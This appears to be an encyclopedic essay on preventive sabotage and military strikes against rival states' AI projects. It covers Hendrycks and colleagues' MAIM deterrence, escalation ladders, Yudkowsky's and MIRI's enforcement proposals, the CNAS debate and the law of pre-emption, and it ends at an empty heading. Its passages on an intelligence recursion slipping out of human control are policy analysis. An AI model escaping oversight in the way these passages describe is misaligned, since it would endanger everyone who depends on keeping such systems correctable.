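# Preventive sabotage and strikes against suspected rival AI projects on disputed intelligence

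## What a preventive attack on an AI project would be

A preventive attack on an AI project is one state's attack on another's effort to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), made before that effort has produced the danger the attacker fears. It might be quiet sabotage, a cyberattack or an air strike. Much of the present debate goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argued that great powers would sabotage any rival who made a bid for dominance through superintelligence, which it defined as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the nearer goal, is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks.

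Suppose one government's analysts suspect that a rival has secretly begun to let AI systems do all of its AI research. Satellite images show a data centre that seems to draw more electricity than its declared business needs, a dozen well-known researchers have stopped publishing, and one intercepted conversation can be read two ways. One agency concludes that the rival could within months be too far ahead to catch. Another concludes from the same evidence that a company is training an ordinary commercial model and hiding it from competitors. The rival's government denies everything, as it would in either case. The first government's leader has to decide whether to wait, protest, sabotage the site or bomb it.

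The case is invented, but the terms of the debate are easiest to explain with it in view.

### What there is to attack

The core of a frontier AI project (one that builds the most capable systems of its day) is the data centre, a building or campus that holds tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, with their power supply and cooling. Developers call the chips and the time on them compute, and they need it both to train a model and to run it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its tasks. The weights make up the trained system and fit in files that anyone with access can copy, so the loss of a data centre does not destroy a model whose weights are stored elsewhere.

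An AI project also includes its researchers and the methods they have worked out, such as which data to use, how to arrange the training, and which ideas failed. These methods are hard to keep secret. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, lists stolen secrets, blog posts and talk at San Francisco house parties among the ways American ideas reach Chinese developers.

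Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, describes an even wider range of targets. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes chip foundries, power stations and transmission lines, factories that build AI into their products, and the investors who fund all of this.

The analysts in the invented case suspect an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term for fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design the next generation of AI systems, and that generation designs the one after. In AI-assisted research, which AI companies do every day, the machines write code and run tests while people choose the problems and judge the results. In a recursion, the machines would do all of this. A developer with one competent artificial researcher could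 copy it thousands of times and run the copies day and night. The fear is that progress would then speed up until a lead of a few months became one that nobody could close. A laboratory could also move gradually from assisted to autonomous research as its staff checked less and less of what the machines proposed, which is one reason two agencies might interpret the same file differently.

A state might fear a rival's lead in AGI enough to attack because of the power AGI could bring. Mueller lists four capabilities that AGI's advocates have said it could give a state: military and cyber power that others cannot defend against, defences that hold even against a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's politics. He reports these as claims, and some contributors to the same volume do not believe them. James Fearon, for example, thinks it unlikely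 that AGI could give a state high confidence in a disarming strike against well-protected nuclear forces. The contributors also disagree on timing. Writing in 2025, Miles Brundage forecast AI capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, while Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. Mueller argues that what leaders believe about these questions matters more to the decision to attack than what is true. His *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) suggests that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and nearness they cannot judge.

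### Forms of attack

A preventive attack aims to stop a threat that may arise later, while a pre-emptive attack aims to strike before an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. If the analysts had evidence that the rival would use a finished system tonight to blind their country's radars, an attack this afternoon would be pre-emptive. In the case described, it would be preventive, because the rival may never acquire the capability, or may acquire it and never use it. The distinction matters legally because a pre-emptive war may be lawful, but a preventive one usually is not.

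Mueller deliberately defines preventive attack loosely, as any use of armed force, or of related means such as cyberattack, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether. His definition excludes the tools of normal peaceful competition, so banning chip exports or hiring away a rival's best engineers would not count. Preventive war in the strict sense is narrower, and means a war that a state starts because it expects to fight later otherwise and thinks fighting now is better.

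Within this broad class he distinguishes attacks by their targets, by their means, by how extreme they are (how destructive, and how outrageous) and by how readily the victim can tell who did it. The main forms are these:

- Covert sabotage, where the attacker hopes that the victim will see a malfunction, or at least will be unable to prove who caused it. A training run fails, say, or a model comes out worse than it should.
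- An overt cyberattack, which disables computers or the systems that support them, and which the attacker does not try to hide.
- A kinetic attack, meaning physical destruction by missiles, bombs or drones.
- Action against people, from threats and corruption to assassination.
- Coercion and information warfare, which damage nothing directly but may frighten or mislead the people who run, staff or finance a project.

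More extreme attacks are not always easier to trace. Assassination is extreme, yet the state responsible may be able to deny it. A missile strike leaves little room for denial, and Mueller thinks it safe to presume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. He adds that attacks small or subtle enough to conceal may achieve less.

Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They describe an escalation ladder, which is a list of actions ordered from mild to severe. It starts with covert cyberattacks and rises to strikes on data centres, which they consider probably unnecessary. Under dire circumstances, it extends to broader hostilities or threats against things unrelated to AI.

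A state that is behind might attack, but so might a country that had built AGI first and wanted to keep others from building their own. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low, but found preventive attack more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

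### Red lines, threats and warnings

A red line is an act that a state says or implies will trigger its response. The government in the invented case might have told its rival a year earlier that fully automated AI research would be such an act. According to Mueller, an exact line makes the threat easier to believe but lets the rival safely go right up to it, while a vaguer warning might keep the rival further away. Leaders who want flexibility also dislike committing themselves in advance, and Mueller finds many recent cases in which American and Russian leaders did not follow through.

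A threat can deter by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it likely to fail. For example, if a rival expects saboteurs to ruin any automated research programme it starts, it has less reason to start one. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm beyond the failure of the act, such as a trade embargo or an attack on military bases.

Denial and punishment can also protect a state's own AI project from attack, which is the use Mueller mostly writes about. Denial then means active defences, concealment, hardened sites and enough spare capacity to survive any single loss. Punishment means retaliation, which requires the victim to know who attacked. He adds reassurance and reward, which try to make leaving the project alone look more attractive than attacking it. A state might share technology or let outsiders observe its work. These approaches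 can conflict, because a country cannot protect its data centres as fully as possible and also leave them exposed to prove its good intentions.

All of this depends on detecting when a rival crosses the line. A false alarm is a warning that the rival is crossing it when it is not, and a missed detection is a crossing that triggers no warning. In the invented case, the agency that urges action risks a false alarm, while the agency that urges patience risks a missed detection. A government can reduce missed detections by requiring less evidence before it sounds the alarm, but it will then have more false alarms. How far it should trust a given warning also depends on the base rate, which is how likely a violation was before any warning arrived.

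### The United States and China in late 2026

Most writers on preventive attack have the United States and China in mind. By most outside estimates, American companies are ahead, though not by much. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. It estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

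ChinaTalk also estimates the lag at six to seven months, and says it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow American ones. One way to follow is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that the lag could reach nine months, partly because of export controls on chips and American efforts to stop distillation.

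Chinese state media describe the gap differently. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record, and credited a widening group of developers beyond DeepSeek, the company whose model shook American technology stocks in early 2025. This figure may not conflict with the estimates in months, because models released half a year apart can score within a few percent of each other. The two industries also differ in structure. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones.

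Perceptions of a rival's progress do not always match the measurements. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations showed China behind throughout the past year, while commentators kept describing it as about to catch up. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger American lead how large it would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Such comparisons also cover only models that outsiders can test, so they would not include a secret project like the one in the invented case.

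The state in second place might also prefer not to attack. Mueller allows that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans develop AGI first, expecting that China would put it to better use once it existed. An attack would then be counterproductive, and espionage would serve China better.

### The positions in dispute

Advocates of deterrence, led by Hendrycks and colleagues, hold that the prospect of sabotage by rivals can keep any state from seeking AI dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Advocates of enforcement would reserve strikes for a state that breaks agreed limits on AI, or for use as a last resort. Advocates of restraint and resilience want states to stabilize the competition without threatening each other's laboratories, for example through mutual assurances and an AI sector that can keep working after an attack. They include Mazarr,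 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

They part company on the following questions.

- Would leaders really see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their state's survival? Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and begins with what China would expect to happen to it.
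- Can a state tell how far a rival's project has got? Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because he sees no obvious threshold at which to attack.
- How sure should a government be before it acts, given that some warnings will be false?
- Would the attack work? Hendrycks and colleagues consider a dangerous AI project relatively easy to sabotage. Mazarr replies that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.
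- Would an attacked programme stay down, or come back faster and better hidden? The nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes.
- If the attack turned out to be a mistake, would the victim hit back, and where would the exchange stop?

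## The case for deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

The argument for MAIM starts from the claim that one state's sole control of superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, and that losing control of it would threaten everyone's. States will therefore not wait for a rival to finish building it. Because AI projects are easy to disable, a state that seeks a monopoly should expect to lose its project, and that expectation should deter it from trying.

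### From fear to deterrence

The fullest defence of the first step is Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics published six months after the original paper. Khoja works at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and the essay appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and the centre funds. They argue that the pace of invention matters more than any particular weapon. A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than anyone else could answer them, and might end up able to attack a nuclear power without fearing retaliation. Hendrycks gave two examples in a Lawfare podcast, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025): AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to find nuclear submarines, and AI that designs a working defence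 against ballistic missiles. Fearon disputes this. But if it is even plausible, promises will not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use.

The second step is that an intelligence recursion with so little human oversight might produce a system that nobody can control. Such a system would endanger the developer's allies as much as its enemies. Since the developer's success would also endanger a rival, the rival has reason to stop the project however competent it thinks the developer is.

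Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this that states will act before a rival finishes its AI project. Critics had doubted that governments have the foresight to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones. This is a fair point about preparation, but it does not show that a leader would order the sabotage.

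A leader might not act against a rival's project. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, which policymakers are likely to dismiss as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop it. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's systems were evidently in the middle of an intelligence explosion. On this account, the premise that states will not wait depends heavily on how good the evidence is. It is most convincing when everyone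 can see that the rival's systems are improving themselves, and much less so in the case that opened this discussion, where one data centre uses an unusual amount of power and two agencies disagree.

The fourth step is that AI projects are easy to disable. Frontier development needs enormous data centres, which are hard to put underground, and depends on fragile chip supplies and companies with lax security. If that is right, the fifth step follows fairly directly. A government considering a bid for monopoly would have to expect to pay for the project and then lose it, which is deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks, and the scheme works best if nobody ever carries one out.

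### Up the escalation ladder

The ladder begins with espionage. To disable a project, a state must know where it is and what it depends on, and to tell whether the project is dangerous, it must see inside. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that China hardly needs to spy more, because in AI the United States is "basically an open book". He wanted the United States to spy harder on projects abroad.

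The next step is covert sabotage by hackers or project insiders. Training sometimes gives poor results even without sabotage, so the victim may never learn that it was attacked.

If covert methods fail, a state can turn to an overt cyberattack, for instance on a data centre's power or cooling. The victim then knows it has been attacked and can probably guess by whom.

Above that are kinetic attacks on the data centres themselves, which Hendrycks called "pretty needless" in the podcast. At the top are broader hostilities, which could move the dispute onto one of the older escalation ladders that lead up to war.

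The order matters because a state is supposed to start with the mildest actions. Hendrycks and Khoja describe early, mild interventions as a way to warn a rival that its activity is causing alarm and that worse could follow. A rival that had misjudged how far it could go would then find out through a spoiled training run, while there was still time to stop.

### Keeping the standoff stable

If rivals can all sabotage one another's AI projects, the situation could be very unstable, and the paper proposes several measures to reduce this risk. One is to make the escalation ladder known to all sides. If both sides understand in advance that a cyberattack on a data centre is a limited response to a particular kind of AI project, the victim is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war.

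Another proposal is to build data centres far from cities. Hendrycks borrows the idea from nuclear planning, in which, he says, the two sides came to target each other's military bases instead of cities. Distance also matters for quieter attacks, because the easiest way to stop a data centre may be to disable the power plant beside it. If that plant also supplies a city, the attack cuts power to people's homes.

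The strangest-sounding measure is to avoid hardening, which means protecting AI projects so well that rivals could no longer sabotage them. The reasoning comes from deterrence theory. If one side's projects become immune to mild attacks, the other side has to choose between accepting the first side's dominance and using missiles. Hendrycks said in the podcast that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years to build, make American companies less competitive, and leave the world less stable. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a rival hardens its projects while refusing transparency and talks, others will have ample confirmation that its intentions are belligerent.

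A government that treats good security as evidence of a bid for dominance will raise some false alarms, because a company might protect its model weights from criminals or commercial competitors in much the same way. Refusing to talk is better evidence, but governments refuse to discuss their advanced technology for many reasons.

Inspections would reduce this problem. The proposals include verifying where chips are and using AI systems as inspectors. An AI inspector could examine the code at a site and report only whether the work stays within agreed limits, so the host would reveal fewer secrets than it would to a team of foreign engineers. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, as evidence that rivals will sometimes give up secrecy for the sake of stability. A joint off-switch would go beyond inspection by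 letting states halt a project without breaking into it or bombing it.

A state can take some of these measures alone. It can publish its own escalation ladder, put its own data centres in the desert and announce threats. But it needs a rival's agreement to inspect the rival's data centres or install a shared switch in them.

### A default condition, and a temporary one

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM describes the position of the leading AI powers today. They argue that it needs no treaty because these states' AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage, and the states only have to recognise this.

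The same three people have put it more cautiously elsewhere. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that they expect MAIM to become the default as nations recognize the possibility. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing "where the world might be at later", and that he did not think the idea was on China's radar. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were instead describing the default as unstructured preemption, which MAIM's measures are supposed to turn into a more stable form of deterrence.

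The cautious versions are easier to defend. AI projects may well be vulnerable today, but a threat deters only people who expect someone to carry it out. If Chinese leaders had not thought about sabotage in these terms in March 2025, MAIM was not restraining them that month.

The arrangement is also meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off a destabilising push for superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable form of deterrence. The original paper describes a later stage, in which people attempt an intelligence recursion under close supervision and without the pressure of a race. In the podcast, Hendrycks said that states might accept superintelligence if its benefits were clearly shared or the project were multilateral, though only much later.

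### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. MAD works because each side has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a formal model from 2025, shows why a race to AGI lacks this protection. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts with the nuclear case. Let V be the value of winning, π the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it does not, and I the cost of acting at all. Striking first is then worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and waiting is worth about zero, since a state that waits survives. Setting the two equal gives the smallest prize for which a strike makes sense:

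V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose that I is negligible and D is 100. If a first strike has a 90% chance of success, any prize above about 11 justifies it. At a 10% chance, the prize must exceed 900. As π, the chance of success, approaches zero, the required prize grows without limit, and both sides can safely wait.

In the AGI race, waiting is no longer safe. The model assumes that whoever first gets an aligned AGI (one that does what its developer intends) will dominate the other side completely, leaving it unable to retaliate. If the leader's AGI is misaligned, both sides are ruined. Fear of retaliation therefore cannot deter a state that thinks it can win. MAIM can be read as an attempt to find another restraint. If sabotage makes a bid for monopoly unlikely to succeed, the low chance of success deters the bid, much as the threat of a second strike deters an attack under MAD.

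Hendrycks and Khoja use the difference to answer several objections. Critics had argued that MAIM fails because it cannot guarantee retaliation and because victims of sabotage may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard, because under MAIM a state disrupts a rival's project when it sees the project as an imminent threat, without waiting to be attacked. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Their position is clearer than the original paper's, which described a "retaliatory response" to a bid for dominance.

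Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, but the abstract of the original paper uses the term "preventive sabotage". An attack is preemptive only if the danger is imminent. They think a rival with superintelligence would be an imminent threat to other states' existence. But they also think a recursion would probably take months to years to produce superintelligence, which gives other states time to disrupt it. The longer the recursion takes, the more an early attack looks like prevention.

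### Attribution, red lines and the determined rival

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on it, because a state that expects to lose its project has reason not to start, whoever the saboteur is. This is right as a claim about denial, since a burglar alarm also deters burglars who don't know who installed it.

Deniability fits less well with the other proposed purpose of sabotage, which is to send a message. A developer that blames a software bug for its failed training run has received no warning, and may try to fix the bug and start again. If it suspects sabotage but cannot tell who was responsible, it does not know which government to talk to or what that government wants. An attacker that wants to send a message while keeping its role deniable will probably have to leave some hint, which the victim may misread.

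Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM has a red line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence can work without precise lines. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Courts also enforce vague standards, such as laws that require people to act "reasonably". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold such as "AGI" would mean too little to guide anyone, but say that continuing talks between governments could sharpen a vague line over time.

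The power grid is a weaker precedent than it looks, because everybody knows when a grid goes down and the only uncertainty is how the victim will respond. A recursion may begin so gradually, inside a building closed to outsiders, that the two governments disagree about whether it has begun. Talks can clarify what a threat means, but they are much less help in establishing whether a rival has done something it denies.

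Some critics objected that a state threatened with sabotage might as well continue its programme, since it would also lose the programme by giving it up. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even against a rival that will not stop. If other states tie their threats to especially risky methods, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. If it builds defences against sabotage instead, they use up money and effort that would otherwise go into research. Slowing a rival or steering it towards safer methods is a more modest aim than preventing superintelligence, and a more believable one. But it also means that the rival's project continues while threats rise and its sites become harder to monitor.

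### Qualified support from opponents of racing

Two of the three authors who doubted that states would go to war over AI had earlier given MAIM some support. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is not in a state's own interest, even if the state cares only about its security and prosperity.

In the race as its advocates see it, each state gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Only the order of these numbers matters, and it makes racing the better choice whatever the other side does. The model is then revised to include the risks of a hurried AGI, such as losing control of it, and the chance that the winner will not dominate anyone. In the revised model, a lone racer gets 3, the same as if nobody had raced, and two racers get 1 each.

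With these revised numbers, a state still does better to race if its rival is racing, but it gains nothing by racing alone. If a threat of sabotage also made a lone racer expect an attack on its project, its payoff would fall below 3, and a state would do better to hold back if its rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that deterrence could prevent a race and allow more time for research on controlling AI. They think it is most worth considering if there is substantial evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance is close and states have few other ways to respond.

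Proponents of deterrence by sabotage do not think it could last. Chips and training methods are improving, and developers are learning to spread training across many sites. Eventually a state could pass today's frontier without a giant data centre that rivals could attack.

They also worry about what happens if the threats lower on the escalation ladder stop working. Well-funded projects might use AI to find and fix their own security flaws, and better surveillance might make covert sabotage infeasible. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left. In their example, a state wrongly believes its opponent is training the most advanced AI yet at a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. The state considers firing on the site to keep its deterrent credible, but doing so would risk nuclear escalation over a mistake.

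Another difficulty is that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. They must think that going too far could provoke sabotage, which requires believing that their rivals see advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to domination. The paper cites a nuclear-age saying that there is always someone who doesn't get the word.

How deterrence would affect AI is also unclear. States under a deterrence regime might train their systems to work against rivals and to seek power, which could make those systems harder to control. But states would probably train AI to favour their own interests anyway. More time would help safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or racing carries the greater nuclear risk. They trust international cooperation with verification and enforcement more, and regard deterrence as a possible temporary aid.

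### Does announcing the threat add to the danger?

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold had made a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that MAIM requires nations to observe each other's progress and that this is harder than its proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, because rational states that cannot see what a rival is doing would be tempted to strike early even if no one had proposed MAIM. In their view, MAIM only adds structure to a temptation that already exists, and they think escalation is unavoidable without cooperation.

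Whether that is true depends on what states would do if nobody announced a threat. If leaders already fear a rival's recursion and are quietly preparing to stop it, announcing the threat gives the rival a chance to avoid provoking them. But leaders may instead be complacent, and Rendall and colleagues observe that treating superintelligence as science fiction may reduce the risk of preventive war. For MAIM to work, someone has to persuade complacent leaders that superintelligence is a real possibility, and that belief also gives them a motive to attack.

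A public threat also pushes a leader to act on evidence that would otherwise have been too thin. In the invented case, a leader who has never mentioned a red line can wait another month for better evidence and lose only the month, but one who drew the line a year ago has to consider that waiting will look like bluffing. A deliberately vague line reduces this pressure but leaves the rival less certain what to avoid. The advice against hardening data centres has a similar drawback, because leaving them easy to sabotage makes a mistaken attack as easy as a justified one.

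But the approach also has real benefits. An inspection could settle the two agencies' disagreement by establishing whether the suspicious data centre is training a commercial model or running a recursion. A known escalation ladder would give the government a milder option than bombing it. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that states will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage would supply. However, a rival that accepts inspections under threat may fear that it is helping the other side choose targets.

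Their claim therefore holds better once a recursion is visible and leaders are frightened, because the temptation to attack then exists anyway and agreed rules for it are probably an improvement. Before that, a threat without inspections gives leaders a new reason to act without giving them better information. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that the minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. A government can thus announce its threat years before it can check whether a warning is true.

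## The case for strikes as enforcement or last resort, and its standing in law

Hendrycks and colleagues want a threat that nobody has to carry out. Other writers accept that a state might have to bomb a data centre, for one of two reasons. Supporters of a worldwide ban on superintelligence want force to be available against anyone who breaks it. Some American strategists want their government to be able to stop China from reaching AGI first, which would leave the United States free to build its own. The two arguments need different evidence and have different legal standing, even though both could be used to justify the same strike.

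### Force behind a ban

The best-known call for strikes is Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and to cap the computing power used for training. The cap would fall as training methods improved, and it would apply to militaries as well as companies. Countries would sign agreements to stop the work from moving abroad, and would track every GPU sold.

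If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, Yudkowsky wanted member countries to fear a broken moratorium more than a shooting war, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs. The reasoning is that some people would survive a nuclear war but nobody would survive a hostile superintelligence. This conclusion follows easily for someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain, but someone who puts the chance at a few per cent, and doubts that one foreign cluster would add much to it, has far less reason to risk a nuclear war over an intelligence report.

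A breach of Yudkowsky's red line is at least easier to detect than an intelligence recursion, because his ban covers any large unlicensed cluster, whatever its owner does with it. The two agencies in the hypothetical case could stop arguing about the data centre's purpose and ask only how many chips it held.

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Leading developers had already exceeded the upper limit by early 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about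 $500,000 in 2025, or their equivalent outside a monitored site.

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If that failed, members could turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI [artificial superintelligence] development". That wording is broad enough to cover a cyberattack or an air strike. The draft treaty also has a separate article on "Protective Actions". Scher and colleagues compare such measures to past interventions against states that broke arms-control and non-proliferation agreements.

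An attack under this treaty would probably rest on better evidence than a unilateral one. Inspectors would have access to declared sites, and intelligence agencies would compare chip sales, electricity use and whistleblowers' accounts. Scher and colleagues separate secret violations, which verification should catch, from open ones, for which they rely on export controls and enforcement. When a government openly defies the ban, the violation is not in doubt, and other governments only have to decide whether to fight over it.

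The evidence would get worse if research continued, because the computation needed for a given level of capability has been falling to about a third of its previous amount each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would fall below the 10^22 monitoring threshold in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into AI methods too. But a forbidden research group may need little more than an office, which is much harder to find than a hall full of chips and much worse to bomb by mistake.

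It is also unclear who would enforce the ban against the states that lead it. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, and each would rely heavily on its own intelligence about the other. Together they could probably make a smaller country give up its chips. But if American agencies thought China was cheating, the council could hardly order a strike on one of its two founders. An American attack would then be unilateral, even if the United States cited the treaty to justify it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

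### Stopping China from getting there first

The case for a unilateral strike became a public controversy after the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a White House official under Obama. Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without taking a position on whether it is coming. He asks what choices Washington and Beijing would face while both pursue it, when one is about to have it, when only one has it, and when both do.

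He makes nine recommendations, none of which calls for bombing. The closest to a strike is an exercise in which officials would work through when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from AGI. He also wants a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Other recommendations include diplomatic channels with China on AI and preparations to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

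Stokes considers what a "laggard state" could do about a leader in AGI. In a passage quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), he writes that it could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". His final option is kinetic attack, which he calls the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. He still wants the government to study whether strikes would be feasible, including strikes before China has AGI. Officials would have to work out which sites to hit, with what weapons, and how likely a general war would be.

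The headlines went further. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented a last-resort option as an instruction. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor that does not represent the organisation's official views, did much the same. Wilkins and TechRadar both wrongly told readers that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable.

 

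At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This is the most useful part of his proposal, even for those who oppose strikes. A government that decides before a crisis what evidence would be enough is less likely to lower its standard during one. It might also find that no evidence it could realistically obtain would be enough. Stokes accepts that AGI may arrive without any distinct or observable moment, and he doubts that having it would automatically bring dominance. Both points weaken the case for attacking before a rival develops AGI.

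Critics mostly responded to the headline version of the argument. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said it would be the height of recklessness to strike data centres over how China might use them in future. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that such ideas could become official American policy. The editorial did not mention that Stokes had also co-written an argument for talks between Trump and Xi on military AI, which CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) lists beside the report. TechRadar's writer asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres to preserve itself. That question is hard to avoid because most American frontier developers are openly trying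 to build what Stokes imagines China building.

### When a state may strike first

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

Lawyers disagree about whether a state must be attacked before it can use force in self-defence. Those who think it can act earlier usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River and set the ship on fire. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many governments now accept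 a right to act against an imminent attack on roughly these terms. Others read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and hold that an attack must have begun.

A looser reading depends on whether a state has reached its last chance to act, rather than on how soon the attack would come. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, has argued that a state may strike in its last window of opportunity if an enemy has the means to attack, has committed itself to doing so, and could not be stopped later. This reading is the most helpful to someone who fears superintelligence, since a state might be unable to stop a rival that already had it. But the rival must still intend to attack. Automating AI research shows ambition, and perhaps recklessness, but it does not amount to a decision to go to war.

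In 2004 a panel of senior statesmen and diplomats convened by Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, considered threats that are real but not imminent, such as a hostile state acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons. The panel concluded that a worried government should take its evidence to the Security Council, because allowing one state to act alone would mean allowing every state to do so.

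### What governments did about earlier strikes

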